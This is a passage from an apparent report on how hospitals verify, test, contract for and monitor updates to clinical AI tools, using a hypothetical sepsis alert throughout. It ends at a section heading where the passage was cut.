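Changing a model's instructions can greatly improve its overall results but make it worse in one area. In *MedSkill-E²* (2026), researchers changed the "skills" of medical AI agents, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks. Across three models, the change fixed 117 task results and broke five. One model, Atria-Dawn-Preview, gained 35 correct answers overall, but its score on screening clinical evidence fell from 10 to 8 out of 13. Thirteen tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but a vendor that reported only the total would have hidden the loss.

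A prompt can also change without anyone rewriting it, because the software inserts different information. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, gave a language model intensive-care patients' data and an earlier risk estimate, and asked how likely the patients were to need a ventilator within 24 hours. With the same patient data, raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's answer by 26.2 percentage points on average.

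Zeng and Zhang then used a second group of patients to predict who would need drugs to raise their blood pressure. Including the model's previous estimate improved its AUROC slightly, from 0.574 to 0.582, but its individual risk estimates got worse in 46.7% of cases and better in only 28.8%. A vendor that checked only the AUROC would have approved the change. Both AUROCs are close to chance, so the model was poorly suited to this task with or without the previous estimate.

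#### Numerical precision

Changing how a computer does a model's arithmetic can move a patient's score across the alert threshold, even when the weights are identical. This happens only when the numerical error is larger than the gap between the score and the threshold. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how often this occurs on four tasks, including predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For a language model with 4 billion weights, strict 32-bit arithmetic matched the more exact 64-bit reference on all 204,204 decisions. A faster setting that rounds more aggressively changed 41 decisions on one type of chip and 39 on another.

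An 8-bit format had a much larger effect on a bigger model. In a task classifying people as employed or not, the share above the threshold rose from 45% to 54%. The task was not medical, but a similar shift in a hospital alert would greatly change staff workload, and the vendor would need to recheck the threshold.

Medical tests of low-precision models give mixed results. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) compared five models with 7 to 8 billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At 8 bits, no model lost more than 1.9% of its score on three sets of medical questions. At 4 bits, BioMistral-7B lost 19.7% of its score on one set, falling from 21.3% to 17.1%. However, it had little ability to lose, since guessing would get about 25% on these four-option questions.

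Qwen2.5-7B is a more worrying case. When it was quantized to 4 bits, its overall score on open-ended health conversations fell by only 3.0%, but its score on emergencies fell by 26.8%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.0% overall and 2.6% on emergencies. There were only 19 emergency cases, and each model graded its own answers, so either result could be spurious. Twagirayezu and Mitra treat the emergency finding as a reason for a larger study.

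*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) tested eight models of similar size on reworded cases. Most gave equally stable answers at 4 bits and at full precision, but a few were noticeably less consistent at 4 bits. Together, these results suggest that 8-bit versions are usually close to the original, while a 4-bit version needs its own test. The results come from small models, and larger ones may tolerate compression better.

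#### Guidelines and retrieved documents

Medical advice changes, so a model that never changes becomes outdated. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found that the models it tested scored lower on average on medical questions from every year after 2016 than on those from any earlier year. Hospitals can compensate by giving the model access to their current guidelines, but it may not follow them completely.

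In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to clinical recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for current advice. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its responses but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. A response could, for instance, recommend the new treatment but omit a condition on who should receive it.

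Many of these gaps were minor, since 91.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were clinically correct. Smaller models did worse. Qwen3-4B fully incorporated 58.5% of the changes, and only 41.1% of those in which a new recommendation replaced an old one. It repeated outdated advice outright in 5.9% of its responses. Telling it to put the new evidence first reduced that to 4.3%, but did not significantly increase the share of changes it fully incorporated. Another language model did most of the grading. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 300 Qwen3-4B responses, weighted towards failures, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete ones clinically wrong.

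The closest hospital equivalent to the experiment is a document store that holds both last year's antibiotic guideline and this year's. Deleting the old guideline seems sensible, although Zeng and colleagues did not test the models with the new one alone. The committee also cannot assume that the tool will give the new advice just because the new guideline is in the store.

### Recalls and reported injuries

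These experiments scored models on test questions, sample notes or past records, and none measured harm to patients. A lower test score leads to injury only if the remaining steps in the chain also occur. No published study appears to have compared patients' outcomes before and after a silent update to a hospital's AI tool. The nearest evidence comes from recalls and injury reports, most of them about other kinds of medical device.

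The best-documented case of a changed setting with reported harm is a heart-monitoring service run by Philips. Patients wear a recorder at home, software analyses their heart rhythm, and technicians decide which of the events it finds to report to the doctor. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) states that one analysis step was disabled between July 2022 and July 2024. As a result, some events never reached a technician, including dangerous rhythms that should have prompted a call to the patient's doctor. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* lists 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem.

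The mishandled events included rhythm problems that the algorithm had correctly identified, so testing the algorithm alone would not have exposed the fault. Checking the version number would not have helped either, because the recall covers software versions 6.5 to 7.4. Philips' *Statement On Mobile Cardiac Telemetry (MCT) Service and Event Diagnostic Service Recall* (2025) describes a configuration issue that needed no software update to fix. The same copy of the software served 41,282 customers, so one setting could affect many patients. The injury reports do not prove that the missing step caused each injury, and the service is not a hospital alert, but a committee should worry about a setting affecting patients in this way.

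Reports about the TruDi Navigation System, a sinus-surgery device, offer weaker evidence about adding AI to an existing product. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury from the device's first three years or so. After the maker added machine learning, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. Futurism's *Cut Carotids* adds that at least ten of these later reports involved injuries, and that the AI's role is unclear. The reports are unconfirmed. Surgeons may also have used the device more often in the later period, which would produce more reports even if it was no more dangerous.

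Hospitals and patients may not hear about a faulty software version for some time. In July 2026, BMC Medical told the FDA about a defect in one version of the software built into a breathing device for sleep apnoea. It had distributed 20,160 of the devices in the United States. FDA's *BMC Medical Co., Ltd. Recalls Luna G3 APAP (Model LG3600)* (2026) notes that the company had not reported its corrective action to customers.

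Recall statistics suggest that updates cause few of the known problems with medical AI, but the categories they use can miss a changed configuration. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) attributes 68 of 162 recalls to the original software design and only seven to software changes. Companies were still investigating another 37. The FDA lists the cause of the Philips recall as "use error", so a count of software changes would leave it out.

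Two other studies used broader categories. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 113 recalls of 40 devices. Of those recalls, 75.2% were for software problems, such as scans that went missing or went to several patients. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 43 of 903 devices by August 2024. The most common problem, reported for 12 of the recalled devices, was that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. Neither category separates a product that was always faulty from one that became faulty after an update.

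These figures probably undercount harm from hospital decision-support tools, partly because many are exempt from the device rules on reporting injuries. Even for a regulated alert, someone has to connect the injury to the update. If the patient with the wound infection died at the hypothetical hospital, her chart would show late antibiotics and no alert. The February model also missed 100 patients a year, so her case would look like one of the tool's ordinary misses unless the hospital had recorded which version scored her.

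## Managing updates through contracts, re-testing and monitoring

A committee approves one configuration of a tool, and the supporting evidence goes out of date as soon as that configuration changes. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends treating model updates as "governed change events", with version control, validation criteria set in advance, documented approval and a way to restore the previous version. The committee would then repeat a smaller version of its original review each time the tool changes.

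### An update from notice to release

Suppose the hypothetical hospital's sepsis alert is back on the February model, and the vendor wants to replace that model with a retrained version 4.3. The vendor gives 30 days' notice and sends release notes, its own test results and a new manifest. Hospital staff compare the new manifest with the current one, line by line. The hash for the weights has changed, as they expected, but they also find a change missing from the release notes: the recommended alert threshold has moved from 0.60 to 0.58.

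Next comes the regression test, in which staff run both versions on the same cases to find what got worse. The hypothetical hospital has kept the records of last year's 500 sepsis patients, including the time each result arrived, so that neither version sees a result too early. The vendor puts version 4.3 on a test server, and staff replay the records through both versions:

| Stored sepsis cases at the hypothetical hospital | Version 4.3 alerts | Version 4.3 stays silent | Total |
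|---|---|---|---|
| Current version alerts | 385 | 15 | 400 |
| Current version stays silent | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 415 | 85 | 500 |

With the new version, sensitivity rises from 80% to 83%, but 15 patients lose their alert, and a clinician should read those 15 charts. If 11 of them turned out to be dialysis patients, the committee could keep the dialysis unit on the old version until the vendor explained the lost alerts. Staff also replay records from a sample of patients without sepsis to check specificity.

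If the results are acceptable, the tester issues a new signed report with the hashes of version 4.3 and its settings, and the hospital verifies this report the same way as the first. The old report stays on file because it describes the version that scored earlier patients.

Version 4.3 then runs on one ward for two weeks. This limited release can catch faults that do not show up in stored records, such as alerts going to the wrong phone. It cannot measure sensitivity, because a ward that treats a tenth of the hypothetical hospital's sepsis patients would see about two of them in two weeks.

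The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns in its 2026 guide that major updates often return a customer's settings to the vendor's defaults. It calls rechecking them after every update "non-negotiable" and advises hospitals to plan for the gap between installing an update and restoring the settings. If an update reset the hypothetical hospital's threshold to a default of 0.75, the alert would miss more patients even with a better model.

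The committee should decide before the limited release what would trigger a rollback. Rolling back requires restoring both the old model and its old threshold. The guide recommends a short revalidation of the restored version, since the systems around it may have changed in the meantime. With a remote model, rollback is possible only while the provider still offers the old version.

Not every tool needs all of these measures. According to the guide, a vendor's own tests may be enough for a simple, low-risk product, and a separate test system costs money. Under the guide's risk levels, a sepsis alert could be "medium", as decision support where clinicians make the final decision, or "high", as a predictive model that influences treatment. The higher level fits better because missed alerts are hard to notice.

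#### What a regression test costs

Shah and colleagues describe a working system of this kind for Hyperscribe, a tool that turns consultations into chart entries. Each new version had to pass a test on 823 stored cases before release. It wrote ten notes per case, half with OpenAI's models and half with Anthropic's, and the computing cost about $3,600 per version.

Building the test took the most work. Twenty clinicians spent 919 hours reviewing cases and writing the scoring criteria, at a median of 18 minutes per case. If confirming a sepsis diagnosis took as long, the hypothetical hospital would need about 150 hours to prepare its 500 cases. A vendor can spread the cost of a large test set over all its customers, so it makes sense for the vendor to maintain that set and for each hospital to add a smaller one from its own patients.

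### Contract terms

A hospital cannot carry out these steps without the vendor's cooperation, and it has the most leverage before it signs. FDA clearance does not fill the gap, because a predetermined change control plan lets a vendor release listed changes without giving hospitals a right to test them first. The time limits in this table come from the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide:

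| Term | What the contract should state |
|---|---|
| Fixed version | The vendor runs a named snapshot, and changes neither the snapshot nor its settings without notice |
| Advance notice | 30 days for planned updates and 72 hours for urgent security patches, with full release notes |
| Right to test | The hospital can try each update on a test system, and delay or reject it |
| Right to publish | The hospital can share the results of its own tests |
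| Rollback | The vendor keeps the previous version available and helps to restore it |
| Retirement | 12 to 18 months' notice before support ends |
| Incident reports | Notice within 2 hours for critical incidents and 24 hours for others, plus help with the investigation |
| Suppliers | The vendor obtains matching commitments from its own model and cloud suppliers |

The hospital and vendor need to complete some of the guide's sample wording. One clause lets the customer reject updates "that do not meet validation criteria", so the contract has to include those criteria. Another requires the vendor to notify the hospital within 48 hours if performance falls by more than an agreed percentage, which the parties have to fill in. For a sepsis alert, they also need to agree on how to measure performance and define sepsis.

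#### The right to test and publish

The guide's sample confidentiality clause covers "performance benchmarks". If a hospital copied it unchanged and then found that an update misses more dialysis patients, the clause could prevent it from telling other hospitals. Another clause protects reports to regulators, but not the publication of test results. The hospital should therefore add an exception for its own results to the confidentiality clause.

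Restrictions on testing may also come from the company that provides the underlying model. Of the six model providers that Abraham and Bucknall found to restrict benchmarking, only Cohere mentions it explicitly in its terms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader bans on competing uses, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. The two companies are direct competitors, so the case is weak evidence about the risk to a hospital. Even so, the clinical vendor should obtain written permission that covers its customers' tests.

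Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in governance, auditing and academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial aim.

#### Promises that depend on suppliers

Microsoft may give as little as two weeks' notice before a new model version becomes the default, so a clinical vendor that depends on that notice cannot reliably give 30 days' notice of the change. The vendor can solve this by setting its software to use a specific version and moving to the new one on its own schedule.

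Retirement is harder to control. DeepSeek gave about three months' notice that it would retire the name deepseek-chat, far less than the 12 to 18 months in the guide. A second host can sometimes keep a model available for longer. Cohere retired one of its models from its own service in September 2025, but Amazon's cloud kept serving it until August 2026, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A vendor that switched hosts could have kept the model for another 11 months, although the new host's filters and numerical precision would require a new manifest and some re-testing.

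### Which changes should trigger a new test

Rules and contracts often require a new assessment after a "material" or "substantial" change, and the vendor usually decides what counts. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers, each with its own duty. They designed the system for model providers under EU rules, but it can be adapted to the hypothetical sepsis alert:

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty | Example at the hypothetical hospital |
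|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test results move by more than a set amount, or a dangerous new ability appears | Full re-evaluation | The June model's sensitivity is 70% instead of 80% |
| Drift | Outputs for a large, fixed set of inputs shift by more than a set amount | Updated documentation | Scores for a fixed set of invented patients fall by 0.02 on average |
| Component | Someone changes a part around the model, such as a prompt, filter or document store | Disclosure within a fixed time | The vendor adds a 12-hour filter on repeat alerts |

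Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, so a hospital has to choose its own. A capability limit of two percentage points, for example, would be exceeded by a net loss of more than 10 of the hypothetical hospital's 500 stored sepsis cases.

Disclosing a component change in a clinical tool is not always enough. A higher alert threshold, for example, means more missed cases, so any component change that could affect who gets an alert should also require a regression test. The drift trigger needs similar care, because a drop of 0.02 in the score is enough to stop the alert for a patient who used to score 0.61.

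The main objection is that vendors may optimise for the trigger tests, perhaps just by fixing the cases that failed, without improving the tool for other patients. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use tests that the provider cannot see. They expect this to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

The hypothetical hospital treats about 40 new sepsis patients a month, so it can keep replacing old test cases. But if the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every record the hospital tests. The hospital should withhold the diagnoses and score the results on its own computers. It can also use the Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample clause barring vendors from training or validating models on customer data without written consent.

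### How long monitoring takes to find a problem

Suppose that the vendor switches the hypothetical hospital to the June model without notice, and the hospital has to discover the drop in sensitivity from its own results. The number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 137

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, which has a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall to 70%. At 500 cases a year, collecting 137 takes about 14 weeks. In that time the June model would miss about 41 patients with sepsis, 14 more than the February model's 27.

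Smaller falls take much longer to detect, and more patients are missed along the way:

| Fall in sensitivity at the hypothetical hospital | Confirmed sepsis cases needed | Time | Extra missed cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 36 | 4 weeks | 7 |
| 80% to 70% | 137 | 14 weeks | 14 |
| 80% to 75% | 528 | 55 weeks | 26 |

These times are optimistic. Someone has to confirm each case, and staff may find a patient who triggered no alert only when they review charts after discharge. The test also has a one-in-five chance of missing the fall. Staff who check every week instead of once need a stricter limit to avoid frequent false alarms, which slows detection further. For a group with a tenth of the hypothetical hospital's sepsis cases, collecting 137 cases would take nearly three years.

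Counting alerts is quicker because nobody has to confirm a diagnosis. At the hypothetical hospital, the February model raises about 26 alerts a week and the June model about 20. With steady admissions, a test with the same error rates would detect that change in about five weeks. But a winter surge in infections could hide it, and the count would stay the same if an update stopped alerts for 60 patients and started them for 60 others. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also recommends tracking how often staff override alerts and checking results by patient group and type of equipment, because a tool can remain accurate overall while getting worse for one group or type of equipment.

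#### Comparison with a regression test

A paired regression test could have found the June model's weakness before release, but it doesn't always need fewer cases than the 137 needed for monitoring. If the June model missed every sepsis patient the February model missed plus another 10% of sepsis patients, about 80 stored cases would give the same 80% chance of detecting the fall. If it newly missed 15% of sepsis patients and newly caught a different 5%, the test would need about 155.

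The hypothetical hospital already has 500 such cases, so a computer can replay them in hours or days, and no patient goes without an alert while the evidence builds up. The test also shows which patients lost their alerts, which monitoring cannot do unless the old version keeps running in the background.

Hospitals need monitoring as well as regression tests, because a regression test uses last year's patient data and covers only the updates the hospital knows about. Monitoring can detect changes in the patients, the laboratory equipment or the way nurses respond, and may also catch updates the hospital was not told about.

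### Black-box checks on remote models

A hospital can also look for unannounced updates to a remote model by comparing its outputs over time. For the hypothetical sepsis alert, the hospital could score the same set of invented patients every week. A chart summariser's wording can vary even without an update, so a check on it also has to distinguish real changes from ordinary variation.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looks for model changes using the probabilities that some services report for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Requesting one token at a time costs little, so the researchers could check 189 model services every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

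Many services do not report these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method called B3IT that needs only the model's output. It searches for prompts where two or more candidates for the next token are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model produces. In tests that included 131 commercial services, B3IT performed about as well as methods that use the probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the best alternatives that use only the output.

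#### False alarms

Nobody knows how many of the 37 suspected changes were real, since the researchers had no record of what the providers had done. They monitored 189 services for four months, or about 63 years of service in total. If all 37 detections were wrong, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.6 per service per year, which suggests an upper limit, assuming each service was monitored throughout. The researchers kept alarms down by ignoring small shifts and requiring stronger evidence from services with erratic outputs, so they may also have missed some real changes.

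A committee should ask for the number of false alarms per year, because a rate per check can be misleading. Suppose the hypothetical hospital checks its chart summariser once a week with a test that has a 5% false-alarm rate. It would get about 2.6 false alarms a year. If the model changed twice a year and the test caught both changes, more than half of the alarms would still be false. Hourly checks at the same rate would produce about 438 false alarms a year. If the hospital repeated each failed check and raised an alarm only after a second failure, the weekly test would give a false alarm about once in eight years, provided the two results were independent.

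*API-TAIL* (2026) explains another source of false alarms. An honest provider may run the right model with sampling settings, standing instructions or serving software that differ from the tester's. In a simple comparison, these differences can look like a substituted model. API-TAIL is designed to allow for them, but the tester needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on most commercial models.

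Some of these "false" alarms would be useful to a hospital, since new standing instructions also belong in the manifest. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask the vendor what changed and run the regression test, not proof that the tool has become less safe.

Most hospitals have access only to the clinical product and cannot send single-token requests to the underlying model. The vendor usually can, so the contract could require it to run a check using these requests and report every alarm.

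### Whether hospitals sustain oversight

All of this depends on someone continuing the work after launch. In the 2024 national survey, just over half of hospitals with predictive models reported monitoring most or all of them, but the survey did not show how well or for how long they did so.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for ongoing oversight by clinicians. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", which is a stronger claim than the count supports. A study may not describe the hospital's later oversight, particularly if the researchers wrote it soon after launch. Even if the 12 were a random sample with complete reporting, a result of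 zero would be consistent with about one deployment in five having such a mechanism. Yesil does not name the review, so readers cannot check how its studies were chosen or how it defined oversight.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of existing reviews, reaches a more cautious conclusion. It describes oversight after deployment as "unevenly operationalised" rather than absent, and finds little mature evidence from tools in routine care.

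Hospital executives describe a similar pattern. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports on a July 2026 meeting of about 50 people in Los Angeles, organised by CHIME, an association of health IT leaders. Attendees thought hospitals were good at reviewing new tools but had much less to show eighteen months later. One health system's radiology tools had brought permanent training and compliance costs that nobody had put in the business case. These are impressions from a conference, but they fit the published reviews.

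Money is a large part of the problem. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, told the meeting that UCLA Health's IT staff had grown from under 300 to more than 1,000 since a new record system arrived in 2013, while payments for care had not risen to match. In Scientific American, Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. In the same article, the researcher Ravi Parikh said many institutions "are not routinely monitoring the performance" of their products.

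Responsibility for a tool can also become unclear as a pilot turns into routine use. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that monitoring can end up spread across departments, version records can be incomplete, and users' complaints may never reach anyone able to change the tool. A hospital can reduce this risk with little effort by naming one person for each tool who receives the vendor's notices, keeps the manifest and has the authority to suspend it.

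McCaney expects hospitals to choose vendors partly by how well they monitor their products on customers' behalf, because no health system can watch every product. The Hyperscribe study is some evidence that vendors can do this. The share of user comments reporting errors fell from 79% to 30% over three months as developers fixed the problems, but there were only 107 comments and the vendor led the study. Vendor monitoring helps find faults, but a hospital that relies on it entirely has no independent way to find those the vendor missed.

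### The case against freezing versions

Testing every update makes patients wait longer for improvements, some as large as the one Shah and colleagues found when Hyperscribe switched to newer language models. The old version, still in use during testing, may also contain a security flaw that attackers already know about.

A committee can compare the harm from delaying a good update with the harm from releasing a bad one. Suppose a new version would raise the hypothetical hospital's sensitivity from 80% to 85%, preventing 25 missed cases a year. Delaying it by a month for testing would lead to about two more missed cases. Releasing something like the June model untested, and relying on monitoring to expose it, would lead to about 14. If every update were like one of these two and testing always caught the bad ones, a month's delay would reduce missed cases overall whenever the chance of a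 bad update was above about 13%. For a one-week delay, the threshold would be about 3%.

Speed therefore matters almost as much as testing. A hospital with stored cases ready could finish most of its regression test in the first week of the 30-day notice period. The contract should let the hospital accept an update as soon as it passes.

Security fixes need a faster route. The contract can require vendors to release them separately from model changes wherever possible. If the manifest lists unchanged hashes for the weights and prompts, the hospital can install the fix after checking its settings and replaying a small set of cases, which it can do within the 72 hours' notice. If a vendor has to combine an urgent fix with a new model, the committee can install it, watch the alerts closely and complete the full regression test within days. If the new model fails that test and the old one is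 too insecure to restore, the hospital should switch the tool off and return to its usual sepsis checks until the vendor supplies a secure, tested version.

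## Deciding whether to rely on the evidence, and who is responsible

The members of a committee can verify a signature, compare two manifests and replay old cases, and still disagree about whether to switch a tool on. Writing a safety case makes it easier to find where they disagree. It states a claim of acceptable safety for a particular use, gives the evidence, explains how the evidence supports the claim, and lists the remaining doubts. English hospitals already have to write one for health software. US hospitals don't, but a short version for the hypothetical hospital's sepsis alert would fit on a page:

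| Part | Hypothetical hospital's sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Claim | Alerting nurses on adult wards at a score of 0.60 is acceptably safe, provided that staff keep up their usual sepsis checks |
| Evidence | The vendor's signed report (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity), both manifests, and results from the hospital's own patients |
| Link | The vendor tested the weights and threshold that the hospital runs, on similar patients |
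| Remaining doubts | Few dialysis patients in the tests; only the vendor's word for which file is running; no data yet on whether nurses will relax their own checks |

The link deserves the closest look. While the hypothetical hospital was running the June model, the vendor's report was still genuine but no longer supported the claim.

Every sepsis alert misses some patients, so to decide whether the tool is "acceptably safe", the committee should also compare it with the care those patients would get without it.

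A safety case can go out of date as easily as a manifest. Open Health Technology Foundation's *SAFETY.md* offers templates for safety documents that developers store with the software's code, so the two are easier to update together.

### Authority that depends on evidence

In November 2026, Siru Liu proposed that a tool's authority should depend on evidence from the place where it works. Liu's five levels of authority range from informational support to adaptive autonomous management. One document, the "automation scope of practice", records what the tool may do and under what conditions, much as a hospital lists the procedures each surgeon may perform. A second, the "autonomy safety case", links that authority to deployment-specific evidence and the remaining risks. If the supporting conditions fail, the hospital would withhold, downgrade or suspend the action.

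Suppose the hospital's tool also prepares antibiotic orders, and doctors release nearly all of them within three seconds. The tool was allowed to prepare orders on the condition that a doctor checked them, and that check has stopped working. The hospital could stop the tool from preparing orders and keep the alert.

Liu accepts that advice or human-confirmed action may remain the right level of autonomy for some tasks, and does not treat more autonomy as a goal. The examples in the proposal illustrate how to classify tools but do not establish that any tool is reliable. Liu wants independent studies of whether different people would classify the same tool the same way, how much work the method creates, and whether it improves care.

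### Five questions, in order

The order of the questions below, the five outcomes and the table of minimum evidence are a proposal based on the studies and guidance already described. No regulator or professional body has published this sequence, and a committee may have good reasons to change any of these parts.

1. **Is the signer known and independent?** If staff cannot confirm who signed the report, they can stop there. A vendor's signature on its own tests is acceptable, but then someone else has to test the tool too.
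2. **Does the tested model match the deployed one?** The comparison covers the whole manifest, and an unknown entry counts as a mismatch until someone resolves it.
3. **Do the tests cover this use and these patients?** A good result for adults on general wards is not evidence about children or intensive care.
4. **How severe is an error, and can staff reverse it?** A doctor can correct a clumsy sentence in a summary. Nobody can give a patient back six hours without antibiotics.
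5. **Can the hospital detect a change and stop the tool?** It needs a regular check for changes, a named person with authority to suspend the tool, and a way of working without it.

The order saves effort because checking a signature takes minutes, while judging whether the test patients resemble the hospital's own may take specialists days. The committee should not add up the answers into a score, because an independent laboratory's excellent result could then wrongly offset the fact that the hospital runs a different model.

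The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has adopted a policy calling for third parties instead of developers to judge whether clinical AI tools are explainable, according to Hearing Review's *AMA Adopts New Policy for Transparency in AI Tools for Medical Care*. The same reasoning applies to accuracy, because a developer has at least as much to gain from a good result there.

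How reversible an error is depends heavily on how long it goes unnoticed. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a chapter in an online book, calls the delay between an AI system's action and its discovery the relevant safety variable, and argues that the delay grows with autonomy. In its example, an agent submits requests to insurers, and by the time anyone looks, the error is already in another organisation's system. A sepsis alert is an exception because it has little autonomy, yet staff may not discover a missed case for hours.

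### Five outcomes

| Proposed outcome | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Rely | The signer is known, the manifests match, someone other than the vendor has confirmed the results on similar patients, and the hospital can detect changes and stop the tool |
| Rely with conditions | The same, except for a limited gap that a restriction or extra check can cover, such as too few dialysis patients in the tests |
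| Run silently first | The configuration matches and will stay fixed, but nobody has tried it on the hospital's own patients and data feeds |
| Re-test | The hospital knows of a difference that could change the output, such as a new threshold, prompt or model |
| Refuse | Nobody can verify the signer or identify the running model, the hospital cannot stop the tool, or the possible harm is too great for the evidence, and the vendor will not or cannot fix the problem |

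Some tools will need both a re-test on stored cases and a silent run. If a tool is already in use, the committee also has to decide whether to keep it on during testing. Returning to the last tested configuration is usually safest if it is still available.

The AMA similarly wants regular audits of AI that reviews clinical decisions for health plans, including after significant changes to the model, training data or clinical guidelines.

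### More evidence for higher stakes and more autonomy

A wrong suggestion does less damage if a clinician has the time and information to reject it. The minimum evidence should therefore rise with both the severity of an error and the tool's freedom to act. One possible scale is:

| What the tool does | Errors minor and easy to reverse | Errors severe or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | A report naming the exact version, and a spot check by local staff | A signed statement with hashes, a test on local patients and a silent run |
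| Prepares an action for a clinician to confirm | The same, plus a test on local cases | All of the above, plus a measurement of how often clinicians catch wrong suggestions |
| Acts without case-by-case approval | A local test, a complete log and a quick way to undo each action | A prospective study of the same configuration, self-hosting or attestation to identify the running model, and strict limits on which patients it covers |

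The hypothetical sepsis alert belongs in the top right cell. Very few hospitals could meet the standard in the bottom right cell today.

Whether a clinician's confirmation deserves credit depends on what the clinician does. On 24 November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a draft law on clinical AI that defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft excludes checking only a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that the system ran, and letting an action go ahead unless the clinician stops it. It also excludes review by someone who has too many outputs to review, or too little time or information. An antibiotic order that went through automatically after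 ten minutes would not count as meaningfully reviewed, even if a doctor could have cancelled it.

Utah also has a working example of requiring more evidence as an AI system gains autonomy. In its pilot with the company Doctronic, an AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that clinicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI may approve renewals in that class on its own. The pilot excludes controlled substances, pain medicines, stimulants for attention-deficit disorders and injectable drugs. Sampling and audits continue afterwards, and the company must share performance benchmarks with the state's medical board and send monthly reports to the state's AI office, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

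Finding no serious errors in 250 renewals would rule out only error rates above about 1.2%, by the rule of three. In a drug class with 10,000 renewals a year, there could still be up to about 120 serious errors a year, so the later sampling matters at least as much as the initial review.

The pilot's regulators describe the drugs as low-risk, but the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen disagrees. Its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) argues that a renewal often requires judgement about side effects, overdue laboratory tests or interactions with new medicines. A hospital committee can expect similar disputes, and should rate the severity of errors itself instead of copying the vendor's rating.

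Autonomy can also vary from patient to patient. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes letting AI act alone in cases that meet defined criteria and support clinicians in the rest. A hospital using this approach would need evidence about the criteria as well as the model, because a sorting error could leave the AI to handle a difficult case alone.

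### Three hypothetical decisions

The cases below are separate variations on the hypothetical hospital, and the verdicts are judgements with which another committee could reasonably disagree.

| Question | Sepsis alert, exact match | Sepsis alert, threshold changed | Language model behind an alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Vendor, with a local test to confirm | Vendor | Independent laboratory |
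| Match | Yes | Weights match, threshold differs | Unknown |
| Coverage | Adult wards | Only at the old threshold | Exam questions, no charts |
| Serious error | Late sepsis treatment | Late sepsis treatment | Wrong treatment or an omitted allergy |
| Detect and stop | Both | Both | Can stop it, cannot detect changes |
| Outcome | **Rely** | **Re-test** | **Refuse for now** |

#### An exact match with local testing

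Suppose the hypothetical hospital has not yet switched on its sepsis alert. The contract fixes the model at the February version, and the manifests match on every relevant line. In a six-month silent run, the tool flags 198 of 250 patients with sepsis and 490 of the 4,750 without it. Sensitivity is 79%, with a 95% range of about 74% to 84%, and specificity is about 90%. Both are close to the vendor's figures.

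The vendor tested its own product, and the hospital has only the vendor's word for the hash of the running file. These weaknesses matter less here because the hospital has itself measured the running system. It now mainly needs to know whether the system has changed since the silent run, and scoring the same set of invented patients each week can help detect a change.

The committee can rely on the evidence for adult wards, but it should still monitor how nurses respond to the alerts, which a silent run cannot measure. It should keep the tool switched off in the children's ward.

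#### A matching model with a changed threshold

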